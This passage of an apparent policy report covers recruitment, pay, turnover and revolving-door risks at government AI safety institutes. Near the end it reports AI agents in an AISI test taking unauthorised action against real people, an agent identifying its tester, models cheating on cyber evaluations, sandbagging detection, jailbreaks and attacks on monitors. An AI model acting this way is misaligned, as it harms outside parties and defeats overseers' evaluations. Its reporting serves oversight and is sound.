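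In 2024 AISI and the commission tried a faster process called a class approval. The commission agrees to a certain number of exceptional appointments for specified kinds of work before the department knows whom it will appoint. AISI has to stay within the agreed types of role, put candidates through technical and behavioural interviews, and report whom it appoints. The commission monitors this. It started with a small number of posts and allowed more as AISI improved its processes and reporting. It has since given similar approvals to other organisations.

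The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 temporary appointments at AISI between April and September 2025, each for 24 months. They include the heads of testing and of alignment, the chief information security officer, and several research and software engineers. Some of these people do senior work, but others are on the list because a good engineer costs as much as a director. The list leaves out people whose names the government keeps confidential, so 15 is a minimum.

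Open competition exists partly to stop officials from giving jobs to their friends, which is a concern in a field where many of the specialists know each other. The FDA, a union for senior civil servants, objected when the government relaxed the rules to recruit staff for Brexit. The union's *Suspending open and fair competition for Brexit is a worrying development* describes how departments could hire temporary staff in bulk for up to three years, paid up to £142,500, without specific approval. AISI's class approvals are narrower, because its appointments last two years and it has to interview candidates in a prescribed way.

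The Civil Service Commission (2025) says it considered 461 requests relating to exceptions in 2024–25. It approved 421 as submitted and 32 in part, and refused eight. It is hard to tell from these figures how strict the commission is, because departments may seldom send weak requests, or the commission may rarely find a reason to refuse. Publishing the names and job titles is a useful safeguard, because people in the field can see whether the appointments look sensible.

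An exception removes the open competition but not the other delays. For the virologist's post, AISI lists a written application, a screening interview, a take-home test and three more interviews. The successful candidate must then pass a security check that normally requires five years' residence in Britain, and undergo a stricter one that usually requires about ten. Many of the best candidates for the post will therefore be ineligible at any salary. However, AISI says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor visas, and that some other posts need no national security vetting.

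AISI uses a take-home test and a technical interview to find out whether candidates can find faults or only talk well about the subject. If it cut these to match a company's one-week process, it would fill more posts but might choose worse people. It would be better to cut the waiting between stages, when AISI learns nothing about the candidate.

### Does higher pay bring better applicants?

Higher pay might attract more people, better people, or people who care mainly about money. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) describes an experiment that tested this in Mexico, where the government was recruiting about 350 community development workers for some of the country's poorest areas. The government randomly assigned each of 106 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos. All applicants took tests of intelligence, personality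 and motivation for public service.

The sites that offered a third more pay attracted applicants who had earned more in their previous jobs, scored higher on the intelligence test, and were no less committed to public service. Higher pay also raised the share of people who accepted a job offer from 43% to about 58%. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that a 1% higher wage increased the number of people the government could recruit by about 2%.

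If the same held for AISI, raising its top salary from £145,000 to £190,000, a 31% increase, would let it recruit about 60% more people at that level. The real effect could be quite different, because the Mexican applicants had few alternatives as good as the job on offer, whereas an AI researcher on £190,000 could still get £260,000 elsewhere. The experiment is better evidence that higher pay need not drive out public spirit, contrary to a common argument against raising it.

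*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) supports this, with a complication. It reports an experiment in Zambia in which posters recruiting community health workers stressed career prospects in some districts, chosen at random, and helping the community in others. The career posters attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average. But the applicants whom the selection panels chose were more talented and just as public-spirited, and they did better work. In the places they served, 25% fewer children were underweight. Attractive terms may bring in some people with the wrong motives, but a careful employer can turn them down. This is another reason not to shorten AISI's interviews too much.

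American financial regulators are a closer parallel, since they too compete for staff with a rich industry. In 1989 Congress let the main federal banking regulators set their own pay, and in 2002 it gave similar freedom to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Senior specialists at these agencies can earn more than $250,000, well above the ordinary federal pay ceiling.

It is hard to show how much this helped recruitment. Each agency moved all its staff to the new scale at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. The SEC's new scale also came after the dot-com crash, when private employers were hiring fewer people, and just as the Enron accounting scandal led Congress to increase the SEC's budget. Any of these could explain a rise in good applicants.

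*Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (Kalmenovitz, 2021) avoids part of the problem by comparing people within the SEC. It uses the job titles, offices and salaries of enforcement staff from 2002 to 2017 to measure how much each person stood to gain from their next promotion. Lawyers with more to gain tended to work on tougher cases, so money seems to influence how regulators work once they have joined. The experiments in Mexico and Zambia are stronger evidence on whether money changes who joins, even though the jobs were very different.

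Paying more would not be especially expensive. Giving 50 of AISI's most sought-after specialists another £100,000 each would cost £5.75 million a year, including employer's national insurance (a payroll tax) at 15%. That is just under a tenth of the institute's planned annual budget before the recent increase. The harder problem is fairness within government. The specialists might earn twice as much as their managers, and other departments with scarce specialists would ask for the same raises. Companies, which have much more money, could also raise their offers again.

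### What people accept instead of money

AISI doesn't rely on salary alone. Its careers page also offers early access to several companies' models, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish, work with national-security experts, and direct influence on government. An older advert, AISI's *Research Engineer*, says senior researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI have joined. AISI has built a technical staff of more than 100, so the offer appeals to some people, but outsiders can't see how many candidates turned it down or how good they were.

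*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) provides some evidence of how much such benefits are worth. It compared simultaneous job offers made to the same biologist, which removes most of the differences in ability between people. Employers that let scientists do and publish their own research offered salaries roughly a fifth to a quarter lower. If AI researchers accepted a quarter less, a government job at £195,000 would be as attractive as a company job at £260,000. AISI's top salary is still £50,000 below £195,000.

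Companies offer many of the same attractions, which makes the discount smaller. Anthropic's alignment team publishes research, and its job adverts appeal to people who worry about AI's effects on society. But a company can't show staff its competitors' unreleased models or offer them a job that is independent of all the AI companies. This will matter a great deal to some researchers, especially those who think the companies are moving too fast.

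An appeal to public service may not be the best way to present the job. Linos (2018), in *More Than Public Service*, ran an experiment for the police in Chattanooga, Tennessee, that sent residents postcards encouraging them to apply. Postcards about serving the community had no measurable effect, while those about the challenge of the job or the prospect of a long career roughly tripled the chance that someone would apply. People who want to serve may already know that they could do so in the police or the government. AISI's adverts mention the mission but also promise difficult problems and early responsibility, which seems wise on this evidence.

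An institute needs to persuade only enough specialists to fill its posts. Suppose 2,000 people could do AISI's technical work, and one in 20 would give up £100,000 a year to do it for the government. That would be 100 people, enough for the whole technical staff. But if only 40 people have worked on a particular safeguard, one in 20 is two people, and one of them may be unwilling to leave California. An institute can therefore look well staffed overall but have nobody in a subject where it badly needs someone. Raising pay for a few hard-to-fill posts would probably do more good than spreading the same money across all staff.

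Low pay also affects who can afford to join. Someone who has made money from a company's shares can take a pay cut more easily than someone with a mortgage and young children. An institute that recruited mainly people who got rich in the industry would have a rather narrow range of backgrounds.

### Charging the industry

Governments could charge AI developers to fund more and better-paid specialists, much as Britain charges nuclear licensees. The best-measured example is American drug regulation. In the 1980s, drug companies complained that the Food and Drug Administration reviewed new drugs too slowly, and the agency said it had too few reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay for more reviewers, and the agency committed to deadlines.

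A company pays the fee when it applies, and the agency may still refuse the drug. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee for a full application was about $4.7 million. Congress must also keep funding drug review, so that it can't replace taxes with fees. Every five years, the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry, and Congress renews the law.

The fees paid for about 600 extra staff in the first five years. According to a 2002 review by the Government Accountability Office, the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Some of this fall might have happened anyway, but the extra reviewers are a very plausible cause. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that patients gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from earlier access to drugs. Using deliberately pessimistic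 assumptions, they put the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe at no more than 56,000 years.

Critics of the fees worry that an agency will come to see the companies that fund it as customers. The overall safety record does not settle whether this has happened. Of the new drugs approved in 1985–1992, before the fees took effect, 3.10% were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% of those approved in 1993–2000. With a few hundred drugs in each period, the difference is about one drug.

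Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs the agency approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal as drugs it approved at other times. After agency officials found errors in the data, Carpenter and colleagues corrected them and stood by their conclusion. Very few drugs are withdrawn, so the exact figure is uncertain. If the effect is real, it probably comes more from the deadlines than from who pays the reviewers, since any reviewer who is running out of time has to stop asking questions.

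Fees can also bias a regulator. In *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, Kisin and Manela used the fact that American banks' regulatory fees rose in steps with bank size, and found signs that regulators were more lenient with banks that paid more. These banks could switch regulators and take their fees with them, which a drug company that wants to sell in America cannot do. An AI developer would be somewhere in between, since it could delay a release in Britain but would find it harder to give up the whole American or European market.

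Another difficulty in AI is that very few companies build frontier models. If AISI charged £1 million for each of a dozen major models a year, it would raise £12 million, a fifth of its planned annual budget before the recent increase. Developers could easily afford the fee, but if three companies paid most of the total, losing one would noticeably reduce AISI's income, and staff would know which companies they depended on. If the government instead collected a levy based on each developer's turnover and passed it on, payments would be less closely tied to particular tests. The levy would need a law, since developers now give AISI access voluntarily and could withdraw it if the institute charged them.

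Such a levy should not come with a promise to finish tests by a certain date, although developers would surely ask for one. It would do little for recruitment unless the government also changed its pay rules. The US Food and Drug Administration had been collecting fees for 24 years before Congress allowed it, in 2016, to pay some scientific staff up to $400,000, the same as the president.

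## Keeping staff once they are trained

Specialists trained by a government become more attractive to AI companies because they also know how officials test models. Institutes therefore have to expect some of them to leave, and departures hurt small institutes most.

Suppose an institute has 100 technical staff and loses a fifth of them each year. It replaces each person at once, but a newcomer takes six months to become useful. It then loses 20 half-years of work, or ten person-years, so it pays 100 people for the output of 90. If filling each post also takes four months, the loss rises to nearly 17 person-years. If an experienced colleague spends a day a week teaching each newcomer for six months, that adds two person-years.

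An organisation of 1,000 people would lose the same share of its output, but it would probably have several people with each skill, while a small institute may have only one. The table assumes that each person has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, that people decide independently, and that nobody joins in the meantime.

| People who hold each skill | Chance of losing a given skill within a year | Chance of losing at least one of ten such skills |
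|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 89% |
| 2 | 4% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

If ten of the institute's skills each depend on one person, it should expect to lose two of those skills a year. After each loss, it can't properly test new models in that subject for at least six months. The gap may well last longer, because nobody is left to teach a successor or judge candidates at interview.

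A second person for each of the ten skills would cost AISI up to about £1.9 million a year at its top salary, including pension contributions and payroll tax. That is roughly 3% of the annual budget it had planned before the recent increase. Training a colleague from a related field as a deputy would be cheaper, though the deputy would have less time for their own work. The benefit of a second specialist is probably smaller than the table shows, because a company that hires one of the two may also try to hire the other.

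### Who has come and gone

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute listed five leaders on its website. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor. By the end of September, Beaumont had returned to GCHQ, Leung had given up her full-time post, and Irving had announced that he was leaving.

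The institute had three directors in about a year. Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, took over in August 2026, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported.

Leung had held two senior jobs at once. Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, reported that she would divide her time between AISI and the prime minister's office. When she stepped back for personal reasons, both posts fell vacant. A nuclear licensee's vulnerability assessment should flag one person holding two senior posts. The government still kept some of her time. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she became the institute's vice-chair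 and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

Irving explained in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a non-profit to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. He called AISI "my favourite job to date", said that government friction had in many ways eased as the institute got results, and planned to stay on as an adviser. When he joined, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a company, with its computing power and deeper access to models. He now thinks he was wrong and that independent researchers can do much more than he had assumed. If he is right, AISI's researchers have less reason to leave for a company, but they could also do independent research at a non-profit.

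None of these four went to an AI company:

| Person | Post | Came from | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | AISI director until 2025 | Civil service | Senior civil service posts for AI |
| Adam Beaumont | AISI interim director, 2025–2026 | GCHQ | GCHQ |
| Geoffrey Irving | AISI chief scientist | Google DeepMind | His own non-profit |
| Jade Leung | AISI chief technology officer until September 2026 | OpenAI | Part-time roles at AISI, the AI Taskforce and Stanford |

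Staff who leave the institute can still work for the state, as Ilott does. He became interim director general for AI in August 2025 and, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), now leads the taskforce. AISI has also promoted from within. Nate Burnikell, its chief strategy officer, joined before it became an institute and most recently led its technical research and evaluation teams before his promotion, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

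But these are the most visible people, and four cases are little evidence of whether the engineers who run the tests stay. AISI's published staff figure doesn't measure turnover, since it would be just as accurate if the institute had lost and replaced five people or fifty. At least 15 of AISI's two-year appointments will end between April and September 2027 unless the institute extends them or the people in them win permanent posts.

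Politics has been a bigger problem for the American centre than industry pay. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct it. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities, and said only that it had decided to "move in a different direction". PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report in The Hill that the White House forced Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration.

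His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned in July, after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and ABC News mentioned other departures without giving a number. A specialist at an AI company considering a government job will have noticed what happened to Burns. Someone's former employer can be a reason to keep them away from particular tests, but if it can end their appointment within a week, few people will resign from a company to take the risk.

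The European Commission put a long-serving official, Lucilla Sioli, in charge of the EU AI Office in 2024. Many of the office's technology specialists are contract agents, whom the Commission can generally employ for no more than six years. The office therefore has to plan for turnover among the people who would test models, even if they all want to stay.

### Two accounts of the revolving door

When officials leave for industry, the public loses their skill, and the prospect of the job may also have affected their work beforehand. On one account, an official who hopes to work for a company avoids annoying it. Economists call this rent-seeking, or a quid pro quo, though it needs no explicit bargain. A tester might decide that a doubtful result isn't worth an argument with a future employer.

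On the other account, companies hire officials for what they know. The best way for officials to get such a job is then to be seen doing their current one well, which may mean being tough. The chance of a well-paid job later also attracts able people to lower-paid government posts. But officials might also favour needlessly complicated rules that only they can explain to companies.

Which account is right depends mainly on whether companies hire former regulators for their knowledge or for their access to former colleagues. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that American firms appoint 10–29% more former regulators after a sizeable tightening of the rules those firms must follow. This finding fits both accounts, because a firm that faces stricter rules needs people who understand them but also has more reason to want influence.

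### Lawyers, bank regulators and patent examiners

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 58% were still at the SEC when the data ended, and 31% had left for private law firms, which often defend companies against it. Because 93% of cases end in a settlement, counting victories would have revealed little. Instead the researchers looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the case, and whether it charged the company's chief executive.

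SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won larger damages in cases that ended in damages, and did no worse on the other two measures, criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive. The toughest were those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation had won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. This is the opposite of what rent-seeking predicts. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither softer nor tougher than their colleagues.

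On some measures, though, lawyers bound for specialist firms were more lenient if they worked in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC lawyers. Access is likely to be worth more in both situations. The researchers also could not see cases that the SEC never brought, and an official who wanted to do a company a favour would probably do it by not bringing a case. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, called the study creative but thought its limitations were too great for meaningful conclusions. That seems too harsh, because the study is reasonable evidence that ambitious lawyers were not lenient in the cases they brought, though it does not show how they chose those cases.

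Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. They reasoned that if officials were lenient with banks to win jobs, fewer would move to the private sector when enforcement was strict. Instead, more people left for the private sector at such times, and more joined the regulators. This fits the idea that people join regulators to learn the rules and later sell that knowledge to private employers. But the test uses total numbers of moves, and strict enforcement might also lead banks to hire more compliance staff of any background. The researchers themselves call this evidence somewhat naïve because it could miss favours by individual officials.

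They found that about 88% of the people who started at a regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. If departures were spread evenly over the three years, the share leaving each year rose from about 4% to 14%. People with more education left sooner. Regulators' staff still changed jobs less than half as often as people in the private sector, and fewer left during recessions.

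The strongest evidence of leniency comes from patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to their future employers. An examiner who normally grants 60 of every 100 applications would grant about 68 to 71 of every 100 from a future employer.

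Better applications from those firms probably don't explain the examiners' leniency, because the patent office assigns applications within each technical unit more or less at random, and the patents in question later received 21–27% fewer citations, a common measure of quality. The examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, by 6.2–11%, and towards firms near their old university, where they were more likely to look for work. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Together these patterns are hard to explain unless examiners were pleasing possible employers, consciously or not.

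The patent and SEC findings can both be true, because an official could well be tough on most companies and soft on the one they hope to join. The SEC study compared different lawyers and found that those who left for specialist firms were tougher in general, while Tabakovic and Wollmann's patent study compared how the same examiner treated different firms.

### What carries over to AI institutes

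The SEC results apply best to the EU AI Office, since staff at AISI and CAISI don't set penalties. The findings about bank regulators' staff carry over more easily, because well-educated people are hard to keep whatever powers a regulator has. If AISI lost staff at the recent banking rate of 14% a year, its average specialist would stay for about seven years.

A model tester resembles a patent examiner in some ways. Both judge technical work whose quality is hard for others to see, and both know whose work they are judging. A tester can guess even more easily who might hire them later, since only a handful of companies build frontier models. But a patent examiner often decides alone, with a supervisor's approval that Tabakovic and Wollmann describe as mostly a "rubber stamp", whereas several specialists can test the same model and compare results.

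AI companies hire people to find vulnerabilities in their models. An institute's tester who finds a serious one has strong evidence of skill for a job application, so career ambitions probably encourage testers to look for technical faults. Testers are more likely to be lenient in decisions that don't improve their job prospects, such as which dangers to leave untested, how strongly to word a warning, or whether to insist on a finding that a developer calls unrealistic. An institute could reduce this risk by having someone else make those decisions, and by keeping the raw results so that a colleague can check the tester's summary.

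### Remedies and their costs

Most exit rules delay a move to industry or limit what someone may do afterwards. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* describes a rule that barred Robert Khuzami, a former SEC enforcement director, from appearing before the SEC for a year on behalf of his new firm's clients. He may still have been able to advise them behind the scenes. For one or two years after leaving, depending on their seniority, British civil servants need approval for some outside jobs, and the approval can impose a waiting period.

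A complete ban would be expensive for the people it affects. A researcher might spend two years at AISI on £145,000, then have to wait a year before joining a company that pays £260,000. If they earned £60,000 at a university during that year, the ban would cost them £200,000, equivalent to cutting their AISI salary to £45,000 for both years. Many candidates would work this out before applying. Someone who stayed for ten years would lose only £20,000 per year of service, so a ban mainly deters people who plan a short stay, including many who now work in industry.

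AISI could pay people during the ban. If ten specialists a year left for AI companies, paying each a year's salary would cost £1.45 million, and the specialists would still lose the difference between that salary and what the companies would pay. In Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that restrictions on moving could make it harder to attract good people, as do Lucca and colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann's warning should be taken seriously because they found some of the best evidence of bias.

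Narrower rules would keep most of the benefit. A former tester could be allowed to join a developer immediately but barred for a year from dealing with AISI on the developer's behalf. Current staff could be required to report job talks with a company and stop testing its models, as American law already requires of federal officials negotiating for a job. A colleague would then have to take over the testing, which is difficult when only one person has the skill. The requirement also wouldn't cover a tester who hopes to work for a company but hasn't contacted it yet.

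Neither kind of rule stops former staff from remembering how the institute's tests work. They must keep secrets, but they can hardly forget which weaknesses a test tends to miss. When the designer of an important test joins a developer, the institute should probably change the test and plan for the weeks that takes.

A recruit who owns shares in their former AI company has a conflict of interest from the first day. The shares may be worth far more than a government salary, and a harsh finding could lower their value. The institute can make the recruit sell the shares or keep the recruit away from that company's models. Selling may mean a large tax bill or, if the company is private, a long wait for a buyer. The United States lets officials who have to sell postpone the tax on their gains if they reinvest in approved assets. Keeping recruits away from their old company's models reduces the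 institute's capacity for testing. If two of four specialists in a subject own shares in the same company, only the other two can test its models, even though the two shareholders know the company best and would be most useful.

Secondments bring in people who might never resign from their present job. Someone on loan from a university or an intelligence agency has few commercial conflicts, but the lender can ask for them back. A secondee from a developer has the most current knowledge but also the worst conflict of interest, because they will return to that company. They could help with test design in general, but they should not judge their own company's models or see its competitors' secrets. ONR's rule that licensees must arrange for continuity before secondees can leave is worth copying.

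With fixed terms, an institute knows when people will leave and can appoint successors early enough for a handover. On a two-year term, someone who needs six months to become useful and spends the last three looking for work gives the institute only 15 good months. An official would also have most to gain from leniency in those final months, although the SEC study did not report weaker enforcement in lawyers' last year. Terms of four or five years, with staggered end dates, would cost little more and waste much less training.

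Former staff can also form a reserve. Irving's and Leung's advisory roles are informal versions of this. If 20 people left each year, AISI would have 60 recent alumni after three years. Suppose half were unsuitable because they work for AI companies and have conflicts of interest. If the other 30 each gave ten days a year, the institute would have 300 days of work a year, somewhat more than one full-time person provides. A former specialist who can spend a week with a new successor could shorten the gap after the only expert in a subject leaves, though the reserve would not replace 20 leavers. The institute would have to pay these former staff and keep their security clearances valid.

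A technical career ladder lets specialists earn more and gain authority without becoming managers. At the AI Security Institute (AISI), the financial part is mostly in place. Its 2026 advert for a director, *Director AISI*, offered at most £162,500, only £17,500 more than the usual top salary for a technical specialist. A researcher therefore has little financial reason to give up research for management. But someone who reaches the top technical level at 32 can expect no further rises at AISI, while a company can offer one every year.

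One or two more senior grades would give such specialists a reason to stay. The prospect of promotion may also improve their work, as Kalmenovitz's study of SEC lawyers suggests. Paying thirty specialists an extra £25,000 each would cost about £860,000 a year including payroll tax, which is less than paying ten leavers to wait a year before starting their next job. The difficulty is deciding who deserves promotion. If it depends on length of service, the institute will mostly keep the people whom companies don't want. Promoting on merit requires experts who can recognise excellent technical work, and the institute loses some of that ability each time one leaves.

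## Keeping up with a technology that changes within months

Specialists who stay can still fall behind, because AI changes much faster than most subjects that governments oversee. ONR issued its current guide to intelligent customers in July 2024 and is due to review it in July 2029. Frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people can solve completely, when it came out in March 2026. That November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

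The perfect score came from a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. A reviewer who had last checked in the spring would have badly underestimated such models, and one who knew only the perfect score might not have thought to ask about the set-up.

### What goes out of date

Some of a model tester's knowledge, such as statistics, experimental design and how computer networks work, lasts for decades, as does most of a nuclear assessor's. But a tester also has to know which safeguards fail, how to get the best performance out of a model and which tasks are still too hard for it, and any of this can change with the next release.

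Negative findings, which report that a model failed at a task, go out of date fastest. If a tester shows that a model can break into a certain network, that stays true of that model, but a failed attempt shows only that the model fails with a given amount of computing power and help. AISI found in 2026 that letting AI agents use more computing power changed which tasks they could solve, and even how fast the field appeared to move. Old negative findings therefore most need repeating, yet they are the ones a developer would most like to quote when arguing that its model is safe.

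Tests also become obsolete, because a test that every model passes can't be used to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could complete by themselves was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. If an institute starts building a test whose hardest task takes a human expert 20 hours when the best models manage five-hour tasks, models need two doublings to reach the top of the test. That takes 16 months at the old rate and ten months at a five-month rate. If the test takes six months to build, the institute can use it for ten months at the old rate but only four at the faster one. Making the test far harder does not help much, since a test that every model fails is equally uninformative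 until models improve.

Precautions also go out of date as models become more capable. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had been working on a hacking challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovery, and AISI published an account a week later and has since changed its security. Such permissive conditions may have been tolerable with weaker models, but they evidently weren't with these. An earlier warning sign came in April, when AISI reported that an agent in an isolated test environment had worked out which organisation was running it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the organisation's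 research.

### Staying close to the work

If Cohen and Levinthal are right, the surest way to follow a field is to contribute to it. AISI says one of its main aims is to become a technical expert at the frontier, and its publications show how quickly its methods have had to change. In September 2024 its staff were writing about automatically scored tests with hundreds of questions. By March 2026 they were measuring how far models could get through simulated attacks on whole networks.

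Much of this research resembles the work of a developer's own safety team. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method of finding universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It had earlier compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Someone who has built such an attack, or watched a detection method fail, is much more likely to notice a weak defence in a developer's report than someone who has only read about attacks and detection methods.

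Testing models before release also helps keep staff up to date, but their knowledge can still lag behind the released model. In April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but that AISI was unable to verify the final configuration. AISI's knowledge of the safeguards was therefore already out of date when the model was released to the public.

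A company can also refuse access. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Specialists lose little expertise in a few weeks without access, since AISI's interruption that autumn lasted 17 days, about a ninth of a five-month doubling period. A gap matters more if a company releases a model during it, because people may then be using a model that no government specialist has examined.

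Staff can learn things through longer agreements with developers that they would not learn from a single test. AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, announced one with Microsoft in May 2026, and has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. In July 2026 it described attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally, which a tester who sees only finished products would not have access to. Longer agreements also create some dependence, because a company can end them and staff who value them may hesitate to publish harsh findings.

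### One study in detail

AISI's July 2026 study of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is a good example of the skill this work takes. The study put these models four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes how the staff reached that estimate.

They picked two candidates for the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, and gave them 70 short tasks in subjects such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites. Eighteen tasks were within reach of a technical person with little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and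 write) per attempt. The staff then looked for an older closed model with a similar success rate and compared release dates. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part of the study used simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 computers on four connected networks. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

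To do this in-house, AISI needed people who could build a realistic network and judge how hard a task is for a human with ten years' experience. It also needed earlier results, which a contractor hired for one study would not have had. By July it had 96 short tasks, but it used only 70 so that it could compare the new results with older ones, including unpublished results from 2025. When DeepSeek's model refused some of the tasks, staff had to recognise that this did not show a lack of ability, and they got round the refusals by trying again.

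The staff also had to know what the results did not establish. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, and the staff could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to carry out such a long plan. The ranges had no defenders, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not adapt its set-up to them. In the same month, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations, so someone has to check how a model got its score.

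The expert-level comparison is probably the weakest part. AISI reports that GLM-5.2 matched the older models at all four levels, but only eight tasks were at the expert level. If a model could solve half of all possible expert tasks, and consistently solved or failed each one, its score on a random eight would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Two models could therefore differ greatly in expert work and still get similar scores. On all 70 tasks, the standard error would be about six points.

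The computing was cheap. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, so ten runs with the most expensive model cost about $850. AISI also checked its comparisons on all 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task. Five attempts at each task could use up to 24 billion tokens, or about $20,000 at the Opus price, which is less than two months' pay for a senior specialist at AISI. For this kind of testing, an institute is more likely to run short of people than of computing power. Training or modifying models for research needs much more computing power, and without it an institute would have to leave many questions that depend on such research to the companies.

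Parts of the study went out of date almost at once. In mid-July Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3, which a joint British and American evaluation placed above GLM-5.2 but well below the newest closed models, according to Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions*. By September, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done about five months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time in their simulated tests. They wrote for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but the American centre CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) also assessed the model that month and rated it the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks.

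AISI's estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models has held up better than its ranking of models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a different index, from the research group Epoch AI, and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. AISI had cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. An institute can keep its work useful for longer by studying questions such as the size of this gap, whose answers change more slowly than the list of best models.

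### What testing cannot show

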